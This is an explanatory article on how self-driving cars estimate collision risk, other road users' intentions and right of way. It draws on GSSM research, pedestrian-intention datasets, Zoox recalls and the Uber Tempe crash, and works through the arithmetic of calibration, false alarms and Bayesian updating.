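In their 2025 paper, Jiao and colleagues replaced the statistical model with a neural network and called the result the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM). The score is now the base-10 logarithm of n, so a score of 3 means n is 1,000. Some versions also use the weather, the lighting, the road surface and the previous 2.5 seconds of motion.

The training data came from three collections of ordinary driving, with about 522,000 samples from each. One contained lane changes on German highways and another contained encounters at city intersections in the United States. The third came from the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), which recorded more than 3,300 vehicles in six US states between 2010 and 2013. The researchers used only its safe stretches for training and kept its crashes and near-crashes for the test.

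The test set contained 2,591 dangerous events, of which 110 were crashes, and 3,777 safe periods. The main comparison used a version of GSSM trained only on the German lane changes. When it caught 90% of the dangerous events, 81% of its alarms were correct, compared with 67% for a two-dimensional version of TTC. With each measure at its most accurate threshold, the median warning came 2.6 seconds before the impact or closest approach for GSSM and 2.8 seconds before for two-dimensional TTC.

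Adding German lane changes to the SHRP2 training data steadily improved the detection of conflicts between vehicles in neighbouring lanes. Adding intersection data improved the detection of crossing and turning conflicts at first, but beyond about a tenth of the available data, detection got worse. GSSM did poorly on the 31 events involving pedestrians, cyclists and animals. At thresholds that caught at least 80% of them, it raised false alarms in 62% of safe periods on average, though the older measures did worse.

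SHRP2's records don't identify which nearby road user caused each event, so the researchers chose one by a vote among the risk measures and dropped events without a clear winner. The vote included more versions of GSSM than older measures, which may have biased the test in GSSM's favour. Dropping the unclear events probably also removed some of the most confusing encounters.

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that an unusual but harmless arrangement of vehicles can score high, and a common but dangerous one can score low. GSSM treats any gap above the median for its context as safe. If most drivers on a busy motorway follow too closely to avoid a crash if the car ahead brakes hard, a driver who does the same will get a low score.

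### Learning which of two moments is riskier

Li and colleagues use crashes and near-crashes for training, but avoid having to put a number on the risk at each moment. Their network learns from pairs of moments in which one is probably riskier than the other. They build these pairs in three ways:

- They take two moments from the same dangerous event and treat the later one as riskier.
- They take one moment from a dangerous event and one from ordinary driving, and treat the one from the dangerous event as riskier.
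- They take a single moment and make a copy with one change for the worse, such as a smaller gap or a higher closing speed, and treat the altered copy as riskier.

The network gives each moment a score, R. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that moment a is riskier than moment b:

P(a riskier than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))).

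If the scores are 2 and 1, this probability is 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the probabilities as high as possible for the orderings in the data. Some of those orderings will be wrong, because risk can fall temporarily during a dangerous event, but the method tolerates some mistakes.

Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so the comparisons alone don't fix the scale. The researchers therefore tie moments close to impact to a fixed high value. This makes scores easier to compare but doesn't turn them into probabilities. The researchers define the ideal score as the probability of a collision in the near future, but they aim only to put moments in the right order, which they argue is enough for a warning system.

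The network trained on only 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, which yielded about 10,000 pairs for each training run. On held-out 100-Car events, at thresholds that caught at least 90% of the dangerous ones, it raised false alarms in about 3% of safe sequences on average, compared with 17% for GSSM. When tested on crashes from SHRP2, which were not used in training, its false alarm rate rose to 14%, still lower than GSSM's 24%.

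The average warning on the SHRP2 crashes came 6.0 seconds before impact, against 2.6 seconds for GSSM. This is less impressive than it looks, because the test timed each warning from the first moment the score crossed the threshold, even if it then dropped back. The GSSM paper used the last crossing before impact, which is a stricter standard. The network was also trained to rank every moment of a dangerous recording above every moment of a safe one, so it could learn to tell the two kinds of recording apart, raise an alarm almost at once, and be credited with a long warning.

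The paper includes some evidence that the network learned more than this. In one crash, the score dipped as the vehicles' relative speed fell, then rose again as they closed in. Training also required real events, since simulated traffic alone gave poor results. Adding simulated events helped when real ones were scarce.

### When a probability is calibrated

Estimated probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as the estimates imply. When software estimates a 1% chance of a crash, a crash should follow about 1 time in 100. Software can rank moments correctly by risk and still give the wrong probabilities. For example, multiplying calibrated estimates by ten would keep the moments in the same order but make the probabilities far too high.

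Calibration is not enough either. Suppose one moment in 100,000 leads to a crash. Software that always gave a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be perfectly calibrated but would never warn anyone. Software that underestimates risk in rain and overestimates it in dry weather can also look calibrated overall, because the errors cancel out.

None of the three learned methods yields a calibrated probability of a crash. Their developers tested whether alarms went off at the right times, which depends on how the methods rank situations by risk and on the threshold for an alarm. Sampling futures is meant to give a true collision probability, but it does so only if the predicted paths and their weights match how people drive.

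Crashes are so rare that it is hard to test a car's risk estimates against them, just as it is hard to judge a junction by its crash record. Checking an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 to within 20% takes about 100 crashes, which means about 10 million separate encounters. Recording each encounter ten times a second doesn't help, because moments from the same encounter are not independent evidence. By the time a company has collected enough data, it may have replaced the software being tested.

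The car's own actions make the test even harder. When the estimated risk is high, the car brakes and many of the predicted crashes never happen, so the estimates may look too high even if they were correct. Test sets such as the one from SHRP2 can't show whether the estimates are correct, because researchers chose the mix of dangerous and safe periods, and that mix doesn't reflect how often each occurs on the road.

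Engineers can test parts of the calculation more easily. If the prediction software gives each of 1,000 stopped vans an 8% chance of pulling out, about 80 should do so, and a count of 40 or 150 would mean the predictions are off. This test works well for common behaviour. But crash risk depends heavily on rare behaviour, such as pulling out sharply without looking, and there is little evidence about how often that happens.

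An estimate of crash risk doesn't show how sure the software is of it. The software might give a 1% risk both to a familiar situation with thousands of recorded examples and to a tractor with an unusually wide load that resembles nothing in its training data. The second estimate is much less reliable. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 method doesn't measure the uncertainty of its estimates. A driving system that did could slow down for the tractor because its estimate is uncertain, even if the estimated risk is low.

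### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that one moment in every 100,000 is a real emergency. A detector catches 99% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of other moments. Ten million moments contain 100 emergencies, of which the detector catches 99. The other 9,999,900 moments produce about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098,

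or just under 1%. If each moment lasts a second, the car has a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

Catching every emergency would barely change the share of alarms that are real. To raise that share to half, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

The same arithmetic applies to the published tests. In the GSSM test, 41% of the periods were dangerous, far more than in normal driving. When the detector caught 90% of the dangerous periods, 81% of its alarms were correct, which implies about 530 false alarms in the 3,777 safe periods, or 14%. If only one period in 100,000 were dangerous, the same detector would raise more than 15,000 false alarms for each correct one. The comparison with older measures is still valid, but far fewer than 81% of alarms would be correct on the road.

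Requiring a second detector to agree before the car brakes can greatly reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were completely independent, ten million moments would produce about 10 false alarms and 98 correct ones. In practice the mistakes are rarely independent. For example, two risk calculations that use the same wrong position for a cyclist will probably both be wrong.

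The car can also match its response to the probability. Easing off the accelerator does little harm, so it can make sense even if the alarm has only a 1% chance of being real. Braking hard at the same probability makes sense only if it would prevent at least 99 times as much harm when the alarm is real as it would cause when the alarm is false. The harm from braking hard for a false alarm depends on who is behind the car.

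### Zoox's recall for unnecessary braking

In April 2024, two test cars from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, braked hard without good reason, and motorcycles ran into them from behind. Both cars were driving themselves with a safety driver on board. Zoox described the crashes in a chronology it filed with recall 25E019.

The first crash happened in Las Vegas on April 24. The car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and moved from the left side of the car's lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision, the car braked hard, and the motorcycle hit it.

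The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation on May 10. In its closing summary, NHTSA found that Zoox's driving systems had contributed to four collisions, more than the chronology describes. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox updated its test cars in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis in November. In March 2025 it filed the recall, which covered 258 vehicles according to Claims Journal (2025).

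Zoox had told the regulator that neither problem was a safety defect, because the situations were unlikely and the consequences minor. It also reported no further cases after April 28, 2024, and none at all on its driverless robotaxis. But Zoox had introduced temporary measures the day after each crash, so the lack of later cases is weak evidence that the original fault was rare.

Sampling futures can account for this danger if the software includes the traffic behind. It would then simulate hard braking as one of the car's possible plans and count collisions with a following motorcycle as well as those ahead. Software that includes only the road ahead will treat hard braking as if it carried no risk. The GSSM test could not have revealed this problem, because SHRP2's cars had no rear-facing radar and the researchers left out every event in which the other road user was behind.

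## How does a car work out what another road user intends?

The collision estimate for the delivery van used invented probabilities for each of the van's paths. A real driving system has to estimate those probabilities from what its sensors detect about the van and its driver.

*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) distinguishes an intention, such as wanting to cross the road, from an action, such as crossing in front of the car. A pedestrian may want to cross and still let the car go by first. Papers use "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally often, but with few exceptions both terms mean predicting actions.

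### Cues from drivers and pedestrians

How a vehicle's speed changes over time can show whether its driver is preparing to stop. A driver who slows early and steadily towards a junction will probably wait. Position on the road also helps, since drivers often drift towards the line before changing lanes and edge out of a side road before joining traffic. Indicator lamps are the most direct signal, but some drivers forget to use them or leave them flashing after a turn. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of merging into dense traffic, where the self-driving car has to predict from a neighbouring vehicle's speed and path whether that driver will let it in.

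For pedestrians, the main cues are posture, gaze and distance to the kerb. Movement alone can mislead. *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) mentions a person at a bus stop who steps into the road to look for the bus. Software that follows only movement might mistake this for the start of a crossing.

In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) measured how common some of these cues were four seconds before pedestrians in Toronto either crossed or left the frame without crossing.

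| Cue | People who crossed | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the road | 73% | 37% |
| Standing still | 34% | 64% |
| Moving towards the road | 38% | 30% |

Head direction was much better than movement towards the road at separating pedestrians who crossed from those who did not. Movement became informative only in the last two seconds. People who are walking turn their heads before their bodies. But over a third of those who did not cross had also turned to the road, and a pedestrian who is far away may fill too few pixels for software to detect a head turn. Vinkestijn and You also found that other people crossing and a red light for the car were useful cues at long range.

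### Updating a probability as cues arrive

Bayes' rule is a formula for combining cues. The software starts with a prior, the probability before it has seen the cue. It also needs two likelihoods, which are how often the cue appears when the driver will pull out and how often it appears when the driver will wait. If the prior is p and the likelihoods are A and B, the new probability of pulling out is

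pA / (pA + (1 − p)B).

Suppose a car is waiting on a side road, and 30% of cars in that position pull out in front of oncoming traffic. The car creeps forward. Drivers who are about to pull out do this 60% of the time, but drivers who are going to wait do it 40% of the time, often to get a better view. The probability that the car will pull out rises only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or 0.39. Then the car stops. At this point, 10% of drivers who will pull out stop, compared with 70% of those who will wait, so the probability falls to 0.08.

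Now suppose the software has learned likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.05 for creeping forward.

| Stage | Likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4 | Likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any cue | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After the car creeps forward | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| After it stops | 0.08 | 0.54 |

The stop is equally strong evidence in both columns. In the second column, the software treats creeping forward as 19 times more likely from a driver who will pull out, when the true ratio is 1.5. As a result, the software still estimates a more than 50% chance that a stationary car is about to pull out.

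Software can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence repeatedly. If it updates ten times a second and treats each video frame of creeping as an independent cue, the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.96 within a second, even if the likelihoods are correct.

Drivers also change their minds, so before each update the software can assume a small chance that the driver's intention has changed. With a 10% chance of a change before the stop, the overconfident software would end at 0.38 instead of 0.54.

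By the same formula, some pedestrian cues are only weak evidence of crossing. If 30% of pedestrians cross, a turned head raises the probability of crossing to 46% and movement towards the road raises it only to 35%, using Vinkestijn and You's figures. The software can't just multiply the effects of several cues, because the cues tend to occur together.

### Zoox's recall for a confident prediction

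On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. According to Zoox's account, reported by Shepardson of Reuters, the robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the other car would keep moving forward. The car instead stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard but too late to avoid hitting it.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), filed on May 1 as recall 25E029, attributes the recall to an "inaccurately confident prediction". The fault could occur when a Zoox car was travelling above 40 mph (64 km/h) and another vehicle edged out of a driveway at right angles to its lane, then stopped. The software could predict that the vehicle would continue into the lane and plan a path that left too little time to respond when the vehicle stopped.

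This closely resembles the side-road example, in which the software gives too much weight to creeping forward and too little to the stop. But the filing doesn't give the probability that the software calculated, so overconfident likelihoods are only one possible explanation. Zoox's descriptions of the other car also differ. The filing says the car encroached "incrementally", but a public statement quoted by Quartz says it was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. A quick approach would be stronger evidence that the driver meant to pull out, and would make the wrong prediction easier to understand.

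Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the crash. On April 10 it resumed service where speeds were lower, after simulations showed that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. It identified the cause on April 11 and had installed new software on every affected car on public roads by April 17. The recall covered 270 vehicles, including test cars with drivers.

### Planning before the intent is clear

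A car can act while still uncertain what another driver intends. Its planning software can treat that intent as a hidden state, keep a probability for each possibility, and choose an action that works acceptably across them. The general mathematical form is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which takes into account what the car will learn later. Slowing slightly can therefore be worthwhile because it gives the software more time to watch the other driver.

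*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a practical version in which the software plans a tree of paths. The branches share a first stretch, during which the car can still respond safely whether the other driver yields or pulls out. They then separate, so that the car drives on if the other driver yields and stops if not.

Suppose the self-driving car is 60 metres from the side road, travelling at 18 metres per second (about 40 mph), and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 18²/(2 × 6) = 27 metres to stop, so it can watch the other car for 33 metres, or 1.8 seconds, before it has to decide whether to brake. At half that speed it could watch for nearly 6 seconds. This may partly explain why Zoox's fault appeared only at higher speeds.

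Zoox's robotaxi reacted to the other car, but apparently with a manoeuvre that was safe only if the other car kept moving. A branching planner that still allowed for a stop would have had to reject, or at least delay, that manoeuvre.

The planner also needs a rule for when to stop considering an outcome. Zheng and colleagues give 0.95 as an illustrative threshold for treating another driver as committed. The overconfident software in the example reaches 0.89 after one observation of creeping, so it would still keep both branches. A second observation would take it to 0.99, and it would drop one branch. With the correct likelihoods, it would need ten independent observations to pass 0.95. Zheng and colleagues warn that any plan using such a threshold depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are.

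Planning for every possibility quickly becomes impractical. If five nearby drivers can each do three things, there are 243 combinations, and if each driver then chooses among three options again, there are 59,049. The software therefore has to choose which combinations to consider, and may leave out the one that happens.

### Networks that predict several paths

To apply Bayesian updating to a few named manoeuvres, someone has to list them and estimate the likelihoods. Many developers instead train a neural network on recorded traffic. The network takes in the recent tracks of nearby road users and a map of the lanes, and outputs several possible paths for each road user, each with a probability.

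The network needs to predict several possible paths for each road user because the average of two sensible paths may not be sensible. If half the drivers at a junction go straight on and half turn left, a network trained to predict a single path with the smallest average error will choose one in between, perhaps over the kerb. Developers commonly avoid this by correcting only the predicted path closest to the one the driver took during training. They separately train the network to give that path a high probability.

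The software usually computes the probabilities from raw scores by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for "pulls out", "waits" and "turns back" become 84%, 11% and 4%. Networks trained this way are often overconfident. A common correction is to divide all the scores by the same number before converting them. Engineers choose that number using recordings left out of the network's training data. Dividing by 2 here gives 63%, 23% and 14%. The order of the paths stays the same, but the planner has more reason to prepare for a driver who waits.

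Training data contain only one outcome for each encounter. If a driver nearly pulled out but then waited, the recording shows only that the driver waited. The network has to learn the alternatives from recordings of other drivers in similar positions, so its probabilities are least reliable where such recordings are rare.

### How Uber's software lost a pedestrian's track

All these methods need a record of what a road user has done so far. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash includes the software's record of the last few seconds before it.

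| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
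| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its type. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane, but it gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Every time an object's label changed, the software stopped using its past positions, so it kept restarting its prediction for a person the sensors had been detecting for more than five seconds.

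The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the software's design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software assigned these people no explicit goal, though it could sometimes use their speed to predict that they would cross, if it consistently labelled them as pedestrians.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph, so a correct prediction even a little over two seconds before impact could have prevented the crash. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop. It then held back braking for another second, a delay Uber had added to guard against false alarms.

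The prediction error was one of several causes of the crash. The safety operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

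### How researchers label intent

Researchers need examples in which a person's intent is known to train and test a network that predicts it. To get them, they would have to stop people in the street and ask what they had meant to do. Rasouli and colleagues consider this infeasible, so they used other people's judgements of intent instead.

The Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) dataset contains over six hours of daytime driving in downtown Toronto, with 1,842 labelled pedestrians. Five people watched a short clip of every pedestrian and answered "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale. Online workers then gave ten more answers for each clip. The average answer became the intention label.

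On a measure of agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect, the averaged ratings scored 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online. Averaging hides a lot of disagreement, though. The same figures imply a score of about 0.87 for a single laboratory rater and 0.57 for a single online worker. The raters could also agree and be wrong, for example about someone who stood at a crossing to wait for a friend.

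What pedestrians do next provides a partial check on raters' judgments of their intent. Of the pedestrians in PIE, 512 seemed to want to cross and did so in front of the car, 898 seemed to want to cross but did not, and 430 seemed not to want to. Only two people crossed after raters judged that they did not want to. This suggests that raters rarely missed an intention to cross, but nobody knows how many of the 898 really wanted to.

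*Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, 2017) describes an older dataset, Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD), which has much weaker intention labels. Researchers labelled people "no intention" if they did not interact with the car or seemed irrelevant, and labelled everyone else "intends to cross". Because of this bias, Rasouli and Kotseruba, who helped to create both datasets, chose not to use JAAD's intention labels in their 2024 tests.

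Most studies of either dataset therefore use the later action as the label. As with the van driver, this label doesn't distinguish people who wanted to go but waited from people who never meant to go.

*PSI* (2021) describes a third dataset, in which 9 to 24 people watched each video and judged the pedestrian's intention frame by frame, giving a reason whenever their judgement changed. Unlike a single label for the whole clip, these labels show when the pedestrian's intention seemed to change.

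### What recent models score

In the standard test, a network receives 16 video frames, about half a second, and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. Three recent networks tested this way are MFT, from *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025); ADAPT, from *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026); and Landry and Akhloufi's network, from *TrajFusionNet+* (2026).

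| Method | PIE | JAAD, everyone | JAAD, without the extra bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFT | 90% | 93% | 74% |
| ADAPT | 92% | 91% | 74% |
| TrajFusionNet+ | 93% | 89% | Not reported |
| Always giving the commoner answer | About 72% | About 82% | About 72% |

The last row is an estimate from published counts. For the smaller JAAD set, *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (2025) lists 495 people who crossed and 191 who did not, so software that always answered "will cross" would be right about 72% of the time. On that set, the best networks barely beat a method that ignores the video. Results on PIE are much better, but all its recordings come from one city in clear weather.

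Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed crossings from false alarms. On the full JAAD set, TrajFusionNet+ missed 18% of the people who crossed, and about a third of its "will cross" predictions were false alarms. On the harder version of PSI, a network in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) missed 19% of crossings, and 24% of its crossing predictions were wrong.

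Researchers usually train a separate copy of a network for each dataset, but a car can't switch networks whenever the street looks different. When Landry and Akhloufi trained one copy of TrajFusionNet+ on two datasets, PIE and JAAD, its accuracy on PIE fell from 93% to 88%. An older network's accuracy on JAAD fell from 83% to 20% because it predicted that everyone would cross. Part of the drop came from leaving out the car's speed, which JAAD doesn't record as a number.

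Predictions about a pedestrian can also change as the car approaches. When Rasouli and Kotseruba tested a network called PedFormer on PIE, its accuracy was 91% if they averaged over the predictions for each pedestrian, but 80% if every prediction for a pedestrian had to be right. A car that acted on every change could brake repeatedly for someone who had not moved.

One to two seconds is also short notice. Vinkestijn and You calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from 30 to 70 km/h, but only 14 of the 40 studies they reviewed tested predictions more than two seconds ahead. They trained networks on PIE to predict further ahead and tested them on JAAD. When predicting four seconds ahead, their own network had a 63% chance of scoring a random pedestrian who crossed above a random one who didn't, where guessing gives 50%. The best older network reached 56%, and most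 of the older networks did worse than guessing.

### How the car's own movement changes the answer

What other road users do depends partly on what the self-driving car does. A pedestrian who would wait for a car travelling at 50 km/h may step out if it slows to 20 km/h. A prediction that ignores this can become wrong when the car changes its plan.

The car's speed is an important cue in the published models. Without it, TrajFusionNet+ identified 76% of the pedestrians who crossed in the PIE dataset, down from 88%. But a human was driving when researchers recorded PIE, and that driver may have slowed after judging that someone was about to cross. The predictions of a network that uses the car's speed can therefore depend on the driver's judgement, which won't be available in a driverless car.

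Rasouli and Kotseruba found that PedFormer's average precision, a measure of how well it ranked pedestrians who crossed above those who didn't, fell from 0.95 when the car was stationary to 0.16 when it was travelling above 30 km/h. The network was least reliable at the speeds where a mistake would do most harm, though much of the drop reflects how rarely people crossed in front of a fast car. Only 25 of the 692 examples above 30 km/h were crossings, so random ranking would score about 0.04 at those speeds, compared with 0.79 on the stationary examples.

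A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a network has learned that people rarely cross in front of fast cars, so it assigns a low probability to a woman at the kerb crossing. The car keeps its speed, so she waits. The prediction counts as correct, but she might have crossed if the car had slowed, so the result is weak evidence of what she wanted.

When a self-driving car merges, its own actions affect what other drivers do. For example, a driver in the next lane might have a 10% chance of leaving a gap if the car stays in the middle of its lane, but a 60% chance if it signals and moves towards the line. Software that predicts first and plans afterwards may use the 10% figure for both plans and never merge. To compare the plans, it needs a separate prediction for each. Yu and colleagues note that this often calls for game theory, in which each driver's best choice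 depends on the other's.

Such predictions can also make a car drive too aggressively. If the software predicts that another driver will brake when the car moves over, it may plan a merge that is safe only if that driver does. But the driver may be looking at a phone, or may be entitled to go first and see no reason to give way. Recorded traffic can't fully test these plans, because the drivers in a recording do the same thing whatever the self-driving car does. Engineers have to use simulated drivers, whose reactions may be unrealistic, or try the manoeuvre with real people on the road.

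## How does a car work out who must give way?

When two cars want the same piece of road, one of them usually has the right of way, but no sensor can detect which. Right of way comes from traffic law, signs, order of arrival and custom. Suppose two cars approach the junction of two similar streets at the same speed and distance. In Germany, if the junction has no signs, the car from the right goes first. In the United States, if every approach has a stop sign, the first car to stop goes first. If only one street has a give-way line, cars on the other street go first. Lidar would record the same distances and speeds in all three cases.

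*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) notes that right of way means different things in different countries. It defines right of way as existing only when two road users might conflict, with only one of them able to hold it at any moment.

### From a map to a rule

A driving system usually starts with a stored map of lanes, stop lines, signs and traffic lights. It uses cameras to check whether the signs are still there and to detect temporary ones.

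The software must match each traffic light to the lane it controls, because a junction may show a red arrow for the left-turn lane beside a green light for traffic going straight on. If the map records each light's position, the software can calculate where the light should appear in the camera image and read the colour there. For a light 60 metres away, an error of 3 degrees in the car's estimated heading shifts the expected position sideways by about 3 metres, which may be enough to pick the neighbouring lane's light.

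Next, the software identifies which right-of-way rule applies. The method in *Comfortable Priority Handling with Predictive Velocity Optimization for Intersection Crossings* (2023) classifies how two vehicles' paths relate to each other and matches the result to a legal rule, such as "right before left". It then adjusts its prediction of what the other car will do. In *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) trace this kind of reasoning back to AnnieWAY, a driverless car that used formal logic to interpret road layouts in a 2007 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

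Most rules have conditions, so the software must also check who arrived first, whether anyone is on the crossing, or whether a gap is long enough. Finally, it must notice exceptions, such as an officer directing traffic, an ambulance with its siren on or a school bus with its red lights flashing. If the software gets each of these five steps right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole sequence right about 95% of the time.

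### Two cars at a four-way stop

Checking a condition can be the hardest step. Suppose the self-driving car reaches its line at a four-way stop 0.2 seconds before another car, and the software's estimate of each arrival time is typically off by 0.3 seconds. If the errors are independent, the estimated gap between the two arrivals is typically off by √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42 seconds. The true gap is 0.2/0.42 = 0.47 times that error. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the software gets the order right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

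| True difference in arrival | Right order, with errors of 0.3 s | Right order, with errors of 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 59% | 76% |
| 0.2 s | 68% | 92% |
| 0.5 s | 88% | Over 99% |
| 1.0 s | 99% | Over 99% |

Better sensors would help less than the table suggests, because the other driver also has to judge the order. If the car and the driver are each right 68% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree 56% of the time, including harmless cases where both have the order wrong. In 22% of cases both believe they are first, and in another 22% both wait for the other. Even if the car measured the order perfectly, they would still disagree 32% of the time.

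In most US states, when two cars arrive at the same time, the driver on the left must yield to the one on the right. But the rule doesn't specify how close together the arrivals must be to count as a tie. If the software treats any gap under half a second as a tie, it is still unclear who must yield when cars arrive about half a second apart.

What counts as stopping is also unclear, because many drivers never come to a complete stop. The Irish Times' *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google* describes a 2009 test in which a Google car could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely.

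### Settling the doubt by moving

Human drivers settle such cases by creeping forward or holding back. According to Fortune (2015), a slow creep at a stop sign is a signal to other drivers. Brad Templeton, a consultant who once worked with Google's self-driving car team, told The Robot Report that drivers who don't assert their turn at a four-way stop usually lose it to someone who arrived later. Google therefore programmed special behaviour for these junctions early on.

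Creeping forward also gives the car more evidence. Suppose it estimates a 68% chance that the other driver will wait, then edges forward while the other car stays still for a second. If 90% of drivers who mean to wait would stay still, but only 20% of those who mean to go would, the estimate rises to about 91%. If the other car also moves, the self-driving car is moving slowly enough to stop.

The method breaks down when both cars hesitate for the same length of time. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, filmed self-driving cars in the United States. He reports in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that at four-way junctions the cars take a very long time to decide whether to go, and sometimes set off at the same moment as another car and stop again. Other drivers then can't tell whether the car is going. Brown's colleague Hannah Pelikan,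 who filmed self-driving shuttle buses, argues that traffic has no "time-out mode". Stopping to show uncertainty can create a new problem, she says, and a car that has been offered space should take it quickly.

In an earlier study, Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one encounter with a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. The car slowed and the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When the family gave up waiting and stepped into the road, the car moved off and they jumped back onto the pavement.

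The adults had offered to let the car go first, and the car neither accepted nor clearly declined. Brown (2024) argues in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that road users combine small movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. By this account, other road users also read a stop as a message, whether or not the engineers intended one.

These studies show in detail how an encounter goes wrong, but not how often. Enthusiasts chose which videos to upload, and an awkward encounter is more likely to attract a researcher's attention than a smooth one. The cars have also changed. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo has been trying to make its cars more "confidently assertive". In the same article, a San Francisco resident says a friend saw a Waymo car roll through a junction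 without fully stopping. This is second-hand evidence, but it illustrates the risk of copying human habits, many of which are illegal.

Following a driving custom can also bring a car into conflicts it would otherwise avoid. In early 2016, Google's project, which later became Waymo, taught its cars to keep to the right-hand side of a wide lane before turning right so that other traffic could pass, which Waymo (2016) calls a social norm. On February 14, a car that had pulled over to do this found sandbags in its path, waited for some vehicles to pass and began to move back towards the middle of the lane. It hit the side of a bus because the software had predicted that the driver would let it in.

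### Comparing what drivers intend with what the rules expect

The bus crash involved two separate questions: whether the bus driver was going to give way, and whether the bus driver ought to have done so. Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán (2012), in *Evaluating Risk at Road Intersections by Detecting Conflicting Intentions*, built a method that estimates the answers separately and treats a mismatch as danger. It works as follows:

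1. The software takes the permitted paths through the junction from a map, along with the point on each path where a driver would stop.
2. It estimates each driver's path and intention to stop from the vehicle's position, heading, speed and turn signal.
3. It calculates when each vehicle will reach the junction, and so how large a gap a driver without priority would have.
4. It estimates the probability that this gap is too small, using data on the gaps that drivers usually accept. This is the probability that the driver is expected to stop.
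5. It calculates the risk, defined as the probability that a driver is expected to stop but does not intend to.

Suppose the software estimates a 0.8 probability that a driver will go and a 0.9 probability that the driver should stop. If the two are independent, the risk that the driver will go when they should stop is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

In practice, what a driver intends to do and what the rules expect are not independent, because drivers tend to follow the rules. *Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety* (Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán, 2013) includes this tendency in its model. The risk is the probability that a driver is expected to stop but intends to go. If the separate probabilities of those two things are 0.8 and 0.9, the dependence hardly matters, because the risk must lie between 0.70 and 0.80. If both are 0.5, the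 risk could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The 2013 model raises an alarm above 0.3, so the assumption about dependence could decide whether the alarm goes off.

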